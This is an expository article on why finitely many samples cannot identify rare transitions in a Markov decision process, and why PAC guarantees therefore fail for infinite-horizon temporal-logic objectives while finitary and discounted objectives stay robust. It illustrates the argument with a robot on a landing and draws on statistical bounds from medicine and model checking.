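# Why finite interaction cannot identify an unknown environment, and what this means for long-horizon guarantees

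## What would it mean to learn an unknown environment with a guarantee?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour towards some objective. Part of the theory concerns guarantees, which are proofs that a learning algorithm will find good behaviour after a stated amount of experience. Whether such a proof is possible depends on the objective, and objectives without a deadline are the hard case.

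A robot is placed in a building it does not know. Its owner tells it either to reach the charger eventually or never to fall down the stairs. The robot may try things out for a while, after which the owner wants it to have learned enough and wants grounds for relying on this. To ask whether anyone can design such a robot, we first have to define "building", "behaviour", "success" and "enough".

### A building with three places

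The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states and actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. These distributions are the environment's transition dynamics. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setting, in which the learner knows the states, actions and starting state but not the transition dynamics.

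*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives a three-state example that fits the robot well. The robot starts at g, a landing with a thick carpet, and can drive left (a1) or right (a2). Driving left takes it to the charger, h, with probability p; otherwise the wheels slip and it stays on the landing. Driving right takes it to the foot of the stairs, q, with the same probability p, and otherwise leaves it on the landing. Once the robot is at h or q, it stays there whatever it does. This environment is M1. A second building, M2, is its mirror image, with the stairs on the left and the charger on the right.

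A policy is a rule for choosing each action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. Some policies look only at the current state ("on the landing, always drive left"), but memory can matter for the objectives considered here. A robot that must fetch a parcel and then go to the charger may need to turn one way in the corridor before it has the parcel and the other way afterwards.

A policy acting in an environment produces an infinite run, an endless sequence of states and actions. Real robots stop, but an infinite run models a task that has no agreed end. Each run either meets the objective or does not, and a policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that its run meets the objective. Since a single infinite run may well have probability zero, this probability is defined using the finite beginnings of runs. The probability that a run begins in a given way is the product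 of the policy's probabilities for the actions taken and the environment's probabilities for the moves that followed. These products determine the probability of every event considered here.

In M1, under the policy "always drive left", the robot reaches the charger on exactly its t-th attempt with probability (1 − p)^(t−1) · p. These terms add up to 1 for any p above zero, so the policy reaches the charger with probability 1, while "always drive right" reaches it with probability 0. If the robot instead drives left with probability x at every step and right otherwise, each step takes it to the charger with probability px and to the stairs with probability p(1 − x). Its chance of ending at the charger is therefore px / (px + p(1 − x)), which equals x.

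The exit probability p cancels, so this policy has the same satisfaction probability whether p is one half or one in a million. Only the wait changes, averaging 1/p steps. "Never fall down the stairs" has the same probability as reaching the charger, because the robot eventually leaves the landing and ends up either at the charger or at the bottom of the stairs. For policies that count steps, the satisfaction probability can depend on p. For example, "drive left ten times, then right for ever" reaches the charger with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is about 10% when p is 0.01 and almost zero when p is one in a million.

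### Objectives with and without a horizon

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for properties of infinite runs. Its formulas combine basic facts about a state, such as "the robot is at the charger", using "and", "or", "not" (written ¬) and a few operators for time.

| Formula | A run satisfies it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a | a holds at the next step | after this move the robot is at the charger |
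| F a | a holds at some step | the robot eventually reaches the charger |
| G a | a holds at every step | the robot is never at the foot of the stairs (G ¬q) |
| GF a | a holds infinitely often | the robot keeps returning to the charger |
| FG a | a holds at every step from some point on | after some wobbling the robot stays upright for good |

GF h and FG h are easy to confuse. In a building where the robot can leave the charger again, a run that alternates forever between charger and landing satisfies GF h but violates FG h. Yang and colleagues show that some textbook control problems fit the notation naturally: balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered car over a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is FG up.

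After 100 steps, an observer can tell whether the claim "the robot stays off the stairs for 100 steps" is true. No observer can confirm the claim "the robot always stays off the stairs", because even after a million good steps, the robot could go onto the stairs on the next one. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed length H such that any two infinite runs with the same first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. In LTL, the 100-step claim is a clumsy conjunction of 100 terms (a, Xa, XXa, and so on), and researchers who want such objectives have designed shorter notations.

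An objective with a deadline of H steps is finitary however large H is, even if it is a billion. The classification doesn't depend on the building either. If p were 1, a single drive to the left would settle whether the robot reaches the charger in M1, but F h would still not be finitary, because for every H there are conceivable runs in which the robot first reaches the charger after step H.

Infinite-horizon objectives differ in what a finite stretch of a run can show. A finite stretch can confirm a reachability objective ("eventually visit a target state") but can't refute it. A single visit to a bad state refutes a safety objective ("never visit a bad state"), but no finite stretch can confirm one. GF and FG objectives can be neither confirmed nor refuted this way. In 1987, Manna and Pnueli sorted all LTL formulas into seven classes. In their scheme, the finitary formulas are exactly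 those in both the safety class and the class containing reachability, so a finite stretch always settles whether they hold.

With a deadline, the satisfaction probability depends on p. In M1, "always drive left" satisfies the objective "reach the charger within 100 steps" with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is about 63% for p = 0.01 and about 0.01% for p of one in a million. Without the deadline, both probabilities are 100%.

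### What the learner may sample

How much a learner can find out depends on how it is allowed to sample the environment. The most restrictive arrangement is one continuing run, in which the owner switches the robot on once and it has to learn from whatever happens next. In M1, a single successful drive to the right puts the robot at the foot of the stairs, where there is nothing more to learn.

Resets reduce this difficulty. If somebody carries the robot back to the landing on request, it can treat its experience as a series of trials from the same starting point. Alur and colleagues assume this kind of access through a simulator with one function that takes a step with a chosen action and another that returns to the starting state. They believe their results also hold without resets.

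A generative model is stronger still. The learner names any state and action and receives a next state drawn from the true distribution, so it never has to reach a distant state to find out what happens there. It can sample from the transition probabilities but cannot read them directly.

A learner with a generative model can always imitate one that has a run with resets, by querying only the state it has just received or the starting state. Yang and colleagues therefore define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a special case of an algorithm with a generative model. A guarantee proved for weaker access thus also holds for stronger access. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an undated bibliography, makes the same point about the results it collects. It also follows that if no algorithm with a generative model can give some guarantee, no learner that can reach states only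 by acting can give it.

### The guarantee

A learner can't be expected to find the best policy every time, because its samples are random and may be misleading. A guarantee therefore allows two tolerances, ε and δ. A policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if its satisfaction probability is within ε of the best that any policy achieves in that environment. For ε = 0.1 in M1, the coin-flipping robot's policy is ε-optimal if it drives left with probability at least 0.9. The tolerance δ is the highest acceptable probability that learning fails because of unlucky samples. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the learned policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of samples determined by ε, δ and the problem's size.

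A PAC guarantee for a safety objective does not by itself ensure that the robot will be safe, because it compares the learned policy only with the best achievable one. In a building where even the best policy avoids the stairs only 60% of the time, a learner that finds a policy that avoids them 55% of the time meets the guarantee for ε = 0.05.

Most of what follows from the definition depends on the order of its quantifiers. It requires that there be an algorithm and a number N, computed from the number of states, the number of actions, ε and δ, such that N samples are enough *for every* table of transition probabilities. (N may also depend on the objective, which the learner knows.) The robot's designer therefore has to commit to N before knowing p. With three states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N might be 100,000. That number would have to be enough whether p is one half or one in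 a billion, and in M2 as well as in M1.

Swapping the quantifiers gives a much weaker statement, that for every table some N is enough. Here N may grow as p shrinks, so the statement can be true but of little use to an owner who does not know p, because she cannot tell from it when to stop. With the stronger order, the PAC guarantee must hold in the worst case, so one difficult family of environments is enough to break it, however well the algorithm does elsewhere.

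Papers on temporal-logic objectives define learning with a guarantee in two ways. Yang and colleagues separate learning from use. The algorithm draws N transitions, stops, and outputs one policy, which must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. They also require N to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

Alur and colleagues have the algorithm output its current best guess after every step or reset, which yields an endless sequence of policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most N policies in the sequence must fail to be ε-optimal. N can be any function of the permitted quantities, and they call the algorithm efficient if the function is a polynomial. This version does not limit when the mistakes occur, so a learner may output good policies for a year and then a bad one, provided the total number of bad policies stays within N.

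The difference is small, because an algorithm of either kind can be converted into the other. An algorithm of the first kind can draw its N samples and then repeat its final policy forever, so at most N outputs are bad. With an algorithm of the second kind, one can run it for N/δ iterations and pick one of its policies at random. If at most N of them are bad, the chance of picking a bad one is at most δ, and the total risk of failure is at most 2δ. Yang and colleagues also consider the choice between the two beside the main point, and note that they could adapt their theorem and proof to the other version.

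### Where the definitions came from

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984 for a setting in which the learner has no influence on the examples it receives. In reinforcement learning, however, the learner's actions affect what data it collects, so if the robot never drives right, it collects no data about what lies there. Research on PAC guarantees in MDPs has partly been about how to handle this problem.

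Fiechter's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (1994) made the problem tractable with a reset operation, which starts every sequence of experiments from the same initial state. The learner has to produce a policy whose value from that state is within ε of optimal, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiechter's algorithm does so in polynomial time for any environment. The objective is discounted reward, a sum of numerical rewards in which later ones count for less, and the discount factor appears in the bound.

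Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, did not rely on the reset. They observed that all earlier results for general MDPs under the standard model were asymptotic. Q-learning, for instance, converges to the optimal values if it visits every state infinitely often, but this does not show how good its policy is after a million steps. Finite bounds existed only for restricted classes of environments, for easier learning protocols such as Fiechter's, or for modified criteria of success.

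The algorithms of Kearns and Singh learn from one continuing run. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, explain that this can work because some state must recur often in a long enough run, and the analysis can treat it as a starting state after the fact. Kearns and Singh's bound depends on the discount factor for discounted reward, and on a mixing time for undiscounted average reward. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps a policy needs before its average payoff settles near its long-run value. Kearns and Singh show why this dependence is needed with a process that leaves a worthless state for a rewarding one with some small probability Δ at each step. Any learner there needs on the order of 1/Δ steps to reach the rewarding state. This process is the landing of M1 with a single exit. The mixing time depends on the transition probabilities,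 which the learner does not know.

According to Strehl and Littman, Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis changed the guarantee to cover the learner's own behaviour instead of a separate policy returned at the end. Kakade counted the time steps at which that behaviour is not ε-optimal from the current state. An algorithm is PAC in his sense if, with high probability, a polynomial bounds this count. The second definition above descends from his. PAC conditions for a learner's own behaviour became common in the field, and *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) gives as one reason that they need no reset, no sampling oracle and no assumption that the learner can reach every state.

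All of this work took the objective to be a reward, which somebody has to specify. For the robot, that means deciding how many points to deduct for a fall relative to a minute's delay in reaching the charger, when the owner only meant "never fall". According to Yang and colleagues, researchers turned to LTL because such reward engineering is difficult. LTL dates from the 1970s and was first used to specify the behaviour of systems for verification.

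Alur and colleagues describe other advantages of LTL formulas. A formula describes the behaviour of the whole run, which is often what the user has in mind, and a third party can check a finished policy against it. The learner also knows the formula in advance, whereas it has to discover rewards by exploring, so an algorithm can exploit the formula's structure. Researchers could also build on a mature theory, which already had methods for computing a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula when the transition probabilities are known.

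When the transition probabilities were unknown, most researchers translated the formula into an automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying it, combined the automaton with the environment, attached rewards to the combined transitions, and ran a standard algorithm such as Q-learning on the result. Many of these methods worked well in experiments. But when Alur and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, they found PAC guarantees only under extra assumptions about the transition probabilities, and neither a general guarantee nor a proof that none could exist. Their own paper and the concurrent one by Yang and colleagues proved that a general guarantee is impossible, starting from what a finite sample leaves undetermined.

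## What do finitely many samples leave open?

The robot does not know one entry in the table, the probability p that driving left from the landing in M1 ends at the charger. With a generative model, the learner can draw N samples of this state and action and count the number k that end at the charger. The natural estimate of p is the frequency k/N. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) surveys statistical methods for this task. It treats each transition as a coin flip with two outcomes, either the next state in question or any other state.

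An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far k/N is likely to be from p. For any margin c, the probability that the frequency misses p by c or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nc²). A learner that accepts a failure probability of δ can set this expression equal to δ and solve for c:

c = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The interval from k/N − c to k/N + c then contains p with probability at least 1 − δ.

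Suppose that 400 of 1,000 drives end at the charger. For δ = 0.05, c is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043, so the interval runs from 0.357 to 0.443. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser range of 0.3 to 0.5 for a coin tossed with the same result. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a range that wide misses p is at most about four in a billion.

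Because the margin c shrinks as one over the square root of N, each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many samples. A margin of 0.0043 takes 100,000 drives. The learner can also solve the formula for N before it starts. A margin of 0.01 at δ = 0.05 takes 18,445 samples, and this number is enough for every p because the calculation doesn't depend on p. Meggendorfer and colleagues require this property, so they exclude several popular intervals, among them the uncorrected Wilson score, that reach the confidence level 1 − δ only on average over the possible values of p.

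To cover the whole table, the learner divides δ among the transitions, so that the risks of a miss add up to at most δ. The margin grows slowly as δ is divided, because δ enters the formula through a logarithm. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 samples of each state and action, the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.073. A learner with a generative model can therefore guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that it will estimate every transition probability in any building of a given size to within 0.01, and it can calculate in advance how many samples it needs.

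The guarantee holds for an N that the learner fixes beforehand. If the learner keeps sampling and stops when the interval looks good, each check adds another chance that the interval misses the true value. Kueffner and colleagues point out that if the checks continue forever, intervals whose width shrinks as 1/√N will, with probability 1, exclude the true value at some point. They found this error in most of the published algorithms that alternate between sampling and checking. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value.

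### A transition that never occurs

Meggendorfer and colleagues also consider five throws of a die in which one face never appears. For δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 0.55, so the interval for that face's probability runs from 0 to 0.55. More throws without the face would reduce the upper end, but the lower end would stay at 0.

The robot's owner can face the same situation on the landing. If driving left leads to the charger with probability p, then N independent samples of driving left all miss the charger with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 10⁻⁸ and a million samples, this probability is about 0.99. When every sample misses, the owner has the same record as if driving left could never take the robot off the landing.

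| True probability p | Chance of seeing the transition in a million samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | over 99.99% | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 300 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 30 billion |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a formula, which they credit to Hanley, for surgeons reporting a series of operations without a single death or complication. If an event has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

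Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, find the largest event probability π for which n independent samples would still have at least probability α of containing no events. Solving (1 − π)^n = α gives the exact value, π = 1 − α^(1/n). For α = 0.05, taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − π) ≈ −2.996. When π is small, ln(1 − π) is close to −π, so π is about 3/n.

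In an example from Carter and Woolson, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing, and researchers want to know whether an additional treatment lowers this rate. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the 90% upper confidence bound on the rate is 1 − 0.1^(1/7), or about 28%, so the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. They can't conclude that the treatment prevents hearing loss, and Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because limited data show no adverse events.

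For a million samples, the rule gives an upper limit of three in a million. Hoeffding's margin for the same record is about 1,400 in a million, because it shrinks only as 1/√N, even when the count is zero. Meggendorfer and colleagues find that the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of each count, is narrower than Hoeffding's for frequencies near 0 or 1. When the count is zero, its upper limit is given by Carter and Woolson's formula with α = δ/2. These methods lower the upper limit a great deal, but the interval still begins at 0.

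The value 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound on p, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article for drug-safety specialists, describes how regulatory guidance uses the rule to classify side effects that nobody saw in the trials, and notes that this can make them look more frequent than they are. The 95% means that if p were above 3/N, an empty record would have had a probability below 5%, not that p is below 3/N with probability 95%.

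Assigning probabilities to the possible values of p requires a prior, which is a distribution over those values before any data come in. Suppose one designer considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, while another gives probability one half to p being exactly 0 and spreads the rest evenly. After N samples without the transition, the first designer still gives probability 0 to the transition being impossible, because the uniform prior gave no weight to any single value. The second gives it probability (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is about 0.999999 after a million samples. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that even priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero. They recommend putting real information into the prior. This is good advice for a designer who has such information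 about the building, but a guarantee for every building cannot rely on it.

### Impossible or very rare

The transition graph records which transitions have non-zero probability. A learner that observes a transition once knows that it belongs to the graph, but however many samples it collects, it cannot rule out a transition it has never observed.

Even for a small building, finitely many samples are consistent with many graphs. M1 has three states and two actions, which makes six state-action pairs, each with three conceivable next states. If the learner has sampled every pair and only ever seen the robot stay where it was, it has not observed twelve of the eighteen conceivable transitions. Any subset of those twelve could have small positive probabilities, so 2^12, or 4,096, graphs remain possible.

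A similar asymmetry arises in estimating how many classes a population contains, such as the number of species. Mao and Lindsay (2007) show in *Estimating the number of classes* that confidence intervals for this number are necessarily one-sided. A sample can support the claim that there are at least forty species, but not an upper limit, because any number of species may be too rare to have appeared in the sample. A learner in an MDP is slightly better off because it knows the list of states, but it does not know which of them can follow a given state and action.

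Researchers who verify systems from samples distinguish between grey-box and black-box settings. In the grey-box setting, as Kueffner and colleagues define it, the learner knows the transition graph but not the probabilities. In the black-box setting, the learner does not know the graph either, which they compare to tossing a coin without knowing how many sides it has. Researchers usually assume a known positive lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities in the black-box setting, because without one, finitely many samples cannot rule out a transition of arbitrarily small probability.

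### Why better exploration does not help

Exploration is often the main difficulty in reinforcement learning, so the learner might have been looking in the wrong places. Suppose the robot must choose correctly between left and right ten times in a row to reach the landing, and any mistake sends it back to the entrance. A robot that chooses at random gets through once in 1,024 attempts on average. A robot that remembers which turns worked does far better, and a learner with a generative model can skip the corridor and sample the landing directly.

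All of this helps the learner collect samples at the landing more quickly, but each of those samples still shows an exit with probability p, regardless of how the learner got there. Samples from anywhere else never show one. Any sampling algorithm therefore has a probability of at least (1 − p)^N of finding no exit from the landing in N samples, a fact that Yang and colleagues use to prove their impossibility theorem. The best strategy is to spend all N samples on the landing, and it fails with exactly this probability.

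Adapting to the data does not improve on this. A strategy can change its plan once it has seen an exit, but until then all its samples from the landing look the same. In practice the learner does worse, because it does not know which state-action pair to sample. If any of 20 pairs could have a rare exit, and the learner divides its N samples equally among them, the 95% upper limit on each pair's exit probability is about 60/N instead of 3/N.

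### Identifiable, but not by a fixed deadline

Yang and colleagues explain their result by saying that finitely many interactions do not identify the dynamics perfectly. A statistician would call the dynamics "not identifiable" only if two different tables of probabilities produced exactly the same distribution of data, so that no one could tell them apart even with infinitely many samples. Transition probabilities are identifiable in this sense, because if the learner samples every state and action infinitely often, each frequency converges to the true probability with probability 1.

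The learner can even settle, in this sense, whether a transition is impossible or just rare. For each conceivable transition, it answers "impossible" until the transition first occurs and "possible" from then on. If the true probability is 0, the answer is right from the start. If it is some positive p, the transition eventually occurs, after 1/p samples on average, and the answer is right from then on. So in every building, with probability 1, the learner's whole graph is correct after finitely many samples.

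This is pointwise convergence, in which each building has its own waiting time. The waiting times have no common upper bound, because p can be arbitrarily small. Uniform convergence, which a PAC guarantee needs, would require a single number of samples that is enough for every building.

A designer who knew that p was 10⁻⁸ could take 300 million samples and see the exit with 95% probability. But if the designer must choose N without knowing p, the building may have p = 1/(100N), and the chance of seeing the exit in N samples is then below 1%.

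Guarantees that hold for each environment separately can still be strong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that works in stages and prove that in each environment, with probability 1, it produces only optimal policies from some finite stage onwards. That stage depends on properties of the environment that the learner does not know, and it appears in the proof but is never used by the algorithm.

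Hoeffding's 18,445 samples are enough for every p only because the margin of 0.01 is absolute. When p is 10⁻⁸, an estimate of 0 is well within that margin, but its relative error is 100%. To estimate a small p with a typical relative error of 10%, the learner has to see the transition about a hundred times, which takes about 100/p samples, so no single N is enough for every p.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, found the same contrast in a harder problem, estimating the total probability of outcomes missing from a sample. Earlier researchers had bounded the absolute error of an estimator that uses the share of observations occurring exactly once. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator achieves a given relative error for all distributions, even if the required sample size may depend on the distribution. They construct pairs of distributions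 that can produce identical samples while the unseen probability differs by a factor of 7/5. The chance of this exceeds 2 in 10,000 at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

The theorem needs infinitely many possible outcomes, so that rarer ones always remain to be found. In a finite MDP, every possible transition eventually occurs and the unseen probability drops to exactly 0, so only the uniform guarantee fails. In the robot example, an absolute margin of 0.01 does not distinguish a landing with an exit probability of 10⁻⁸ per attempt from a landing with no exit. Over an infinite run, however, a robot that keeps trying is certain to leave the first landing and can never leave the second.

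## When does a small error in the dynamics change long-run behaviour completely?

A robot that always drives left on the landing of M1 is in a loop. It leaves the loop within T steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T.

| Steps T | Chance of having left if p = 10⁻⁸ | Chance of having left if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 1 million | 1% | 0 |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 0 |
| 100 million | 63% | 0 |
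| 1 billion | 99.995% | 0 |
| no limit | 100% | 0 |

If the owner treats p = 10⁻⁸ as zero, her prediction is off by one percentage point over the first million steps and by 100 percentage points over the infinite run. The satisfaction probability of "eventually reach the charger" is 0 when p is exactly zero and 1 for every p above zero, so the jump is the same size however small p is.

With a fixed deadline T, the probability 1 − (1 − p)^T is a polynomial in p, so it rises continuously from 0, with slope T at p = 0. Longer deadlines make this rise steeper, and without a deadline the probability jumps from 0 at p = 0 to 1 for any p > 0. The order of the limits therefore matters. The probability tends to 0 if p goes to zero before T goes to infinity, and to 1 if T goes to infinity first.

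*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses nearly the same loop to show that long-run values can be discontinuous. The example has two states that the process never leaves once it enters them, and the objective is to visit the second state infinitely often. Starting from the first state, the probability of success is 0. If the process instead moves from the first state to the second with probability ε > 0 at each step, the probability of success is 1. The example has no actions, so the jump does not depend on how a learner explores or which policy it picks.

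### Errors over a fixed number of steps

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. Suppose the true probabilities that a drive to the left takes the robot to the charger or leaves it on the landing are 0.40 and 0.60, while the owner's estimates are 0.43 and 0.57. The distance between the true and estimated distributions is then 0.03.

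If this distance is at most e for every state and action, then under any policy, the probability of any event that depends only on the first T steps differs by at most T·e between the true and estimated environments. The standard proof uses a coupling, which simulates both environments together so that their runs agree for as long as possible.

Both runs begin in the same state. As long as they have been identical, the policy has the same history in each, and with shared random numbers it picks the same action. In the example, both next-state distributions give the charger a probability of at least 0.40 and the landing at least 0.57, so they overlap by 0.97. With probability 0.97, the simulation draws one next state from this overlap and uses it for both runs. With the remaining probability of 0.03, the true run stays on the landing and the estimated run goes to the charger.

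Each run, taken alone, follows the correct distribution for its own environment, but at any step the two runs separate with probability at most e. The probability that they separate within T steps is therefore at most T·e. If they don't separate, an event that depends only on the first T steps happens in both runs or in neither, so its probabilities in the two environments differ by at most T·e.

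A slightly more careful count gives the bound 1 − (1 − e)^T. The loop attains this bound exactly when one environment has exit probability p and the other has exit probability 0, because then e = p. So no tighter bound holds for all environments.

The bound also applies to planning. Suppose the owner computes the best policy for the estimated environment and uses it in the real one. This policy has the highest estimated success probability, and the estimates for it and for the truly best policy are each off by at most T·e. Its true success probability is therefore at most 2T·e below that of the truly best policy. With a deadline of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, an error of 0.0005 per state and action is small enough in every building, including those with exit probabilities of one in a billion.

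### Discounted reward

Small errors also have little effect on discounted reward, although it sums over an infinite run. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Kearns and Singh use a "horizon time" to measure how far ahead a learner has to look, and for discounted reward it does not depend on the transition probabilities.

The simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh makes this precise. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) states it informally: for any MDP and any ε > 0, there is some ε′ > 0 such that a policy that is optimal in an ε′-close model of the environment is within ε of optimal in the environment itself.

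Jamieson, in lecture slides for a course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives a modern version as an identity:

Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

Here Q is the discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows a fixed policy afterwards. V is what it can expect from a given state under the same policy, and P is the table of transition probabilities. The hats mark the same quantities in the estimated environment. (Inside the inverse, P̂ also includes the policy's choice of the next action.)

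The identity follows from writing each value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so that Q = r + γPV and Q̂ = r + γP̂V̂. Subtracting gives

Q − Q̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

The term with P − P̂ is the error from mispredicting the current step. The other term is the difference in value one step later, discounted once. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives the series I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, which is the inverse in the identity. The total error is therefore a discounted sum of one-step errors along the run.

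If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). An error of e in the distribution over next states then changes the expected value of the next state by at most e/(1 − γ), and adding up the discounted errors gives

|Q − Q̂| ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and e = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.01, where the highest possible value is 100. As a share of that maximum, the error is at most γe/(1 − γ), or 99e. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore works much like a deadline of about a hundred steps. The value of a plan made with the estimated table is again below the best achievable value by at most twice the error bound.

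Suppose the robot in the loop receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger and nothing otherwise. Its expected discounted reward is p/(1 − γ + γp). With γ = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁸, this is about one in a million, close to the 0 it receives when p = 0. But as γ approaches 1, the expected reward approaches 1 for every positive p and stays at 0 for p = 0, so the jump reappears.

### Robust and non-robust objectives

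Alur and colleagues formalise this contrast by comparing environments with the same states, actions, starting state and labels. Two such environments are d-close if no transition probability differs by more than d. (The paper writes δ for this distance, but here δ is the failure probability of a PAC guarantee.) An objective is robust if, for every environment M and every ε > 0, there is a d > 0 such that every policy optimal in some environment d-close to M is ε-optimal in M.

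The definition allows d to depend on M. A learner that does not know M could not work out the required d in advance, so robustness is a weaker property than a PAC guarantee needs. Discounted reward is robust by the simulation lemma. Finitary objectives are robust by the T·e bound, because if each entry differs by at most d, the total variation distance is at most half the number of states times d.

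Safety objectives lack even this property. Alur and colleagues give an environment M and a safety objective such that, for every d > 0, some environment d-close to M has no optimal policy that is ε-optimal in M for any ε < 1. They credit the result to Littman and colleagues and prove it with a slightly modified example.

The following building has the features that the proof uses. On the landing, the robot can wait or dash across the stairwell. If it waits, it stays on the landing with probability p₁ and otherwise goes down the stairs. If it dashes, it goes down the stairs with probability p₂ and otherwise reaches a room where it is permanently safe. The objective is never to be at the foot of the stairs.

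If p₁ and p₂ are both 1, waiting forever succeeds with probability 1 and dashing fails with probability 1. If both are instead 1 − d, a robot that waits forever eventually falls with probability 1, while a dash succeeds with probability d. Waiting before dashing only adds risk, so the best policy is to dash immediately. An owner whose estimates are off by one in a billion may therefore make no mistake in the calculation and still arrive at a policy that is certain to fail in the real building.

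The best policy in the changed building still succeeds only with probability d, so waiting forever is also within d of optimal there. A planner that ignored differences of one in a billion could keep waiting and still do well in this building. But ignoring such small differences would not solve the problem in the example that Littman and colleagues used.

In that example, two actions, a₁ and a₂, keep the robot in a good state with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and otherwise make it leave permanently. The objective is to stay in the good state forever. If p₁ = 1 and p₂ is slightly below 1, only policies that almost always choose a₁ are near-optimal, and they succeed with probability close to 1. If the two values are swapped, the same holds for a₂. Always choosing a₁ therefore succeeds with probability 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, although their transition probabilities differ by no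 more than the small probability of leaving the good state. The impossibility proof for all learners uses such pairs of environments, and M1 and M2 are another such pair.

If both actions leak, every policy in Littman and colleagues' example is certain to fail, so all policies are tied for best. An owner who plans with an estimate in which both actions leak could still choose the right action by luck. Alur and colleagues' modified example removes the tie, which is why they can say that *none* of the optimal policies carries over.

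Since no finite number of trials is always enough to tell p₁ = 1 from p₁ < 1, Littman and colleagues conclude that LTL formulas are "simply too unforgiving to be used with any confidence in a learning setting". Their argument supports this conclusion for a learner that must handle every possible table without prior knowledge of which one it faces. It does not show that a typical building contains such a near-perfect loop.

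For a fixed policy, a tiny change in the dynamics can turn certain safety into certain failure, but a policy that is certain to violate a safety objective remains almost certain to violate it. This is because, for some T, the policy is almost certain to violate the objective within T steps, and by the T·e bound the same is true in every environment that is close enough. For reachability, the directions are reversed. A tiny change can turn certain failure into certain success, but a policy that is certain to reach its target remains almost certain to reach it.

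An owner who assumes unseen transitions are impossible may therefore greatly overestimate how well a policy meets the goal "never fall down the stairs" and greatly underestimate how well one meets the goal "eventually reach the charger".

Replacing the formula with rewards does not help if the learner maximises the long-run average reward. Suppose the robot earns one point for every step it spends off the stairs. Waiting on the landing has a long-run average of 1 if the robot never slips, but 0 if it slips with any positive probability and cannot get back up. Alur and colleagues note that their example shows this objective, which they call limit-average reward, is also non-robust.

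### Environments with the same transition graph

All of these jumps occur when a transition's probability changes between zero and a positive number. A change between one and slightly less than one is an example, because it makes another transition possible or impossible. If both environments have the same transition graph, the jumps do not occur.

Chatterjee proves this with an explicit bound. He measures the distance between two environments by ratios. For each possible transition, divide the larger of its two probabilities by the smaller, take the largest of these ratios, and subtract 1. If R is the result and |S| the number of states, the best achievable satisfaction probabilities v₁ and v₂ in the two environments satisfy

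|v₁ − v₂| ≤ (1 + R)^(2|S|) − 1

For three states and relative errors of 1%, the bound is 0.06. For a hundred states and the same errors, it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.1 requires errors below about 0.05%.

The bound applies to parity objectives. A parity objective assigns each state a number, and a run succeeds if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Every LTL objective takes this form once the environment is combined with an automaton that tracks the formula. The combined environment has the same transition probabilities but more states, and |S| is then the number of combined states. Chatterjee's theorem also covers games in which an opponent chooses moves at the same time as the learner.

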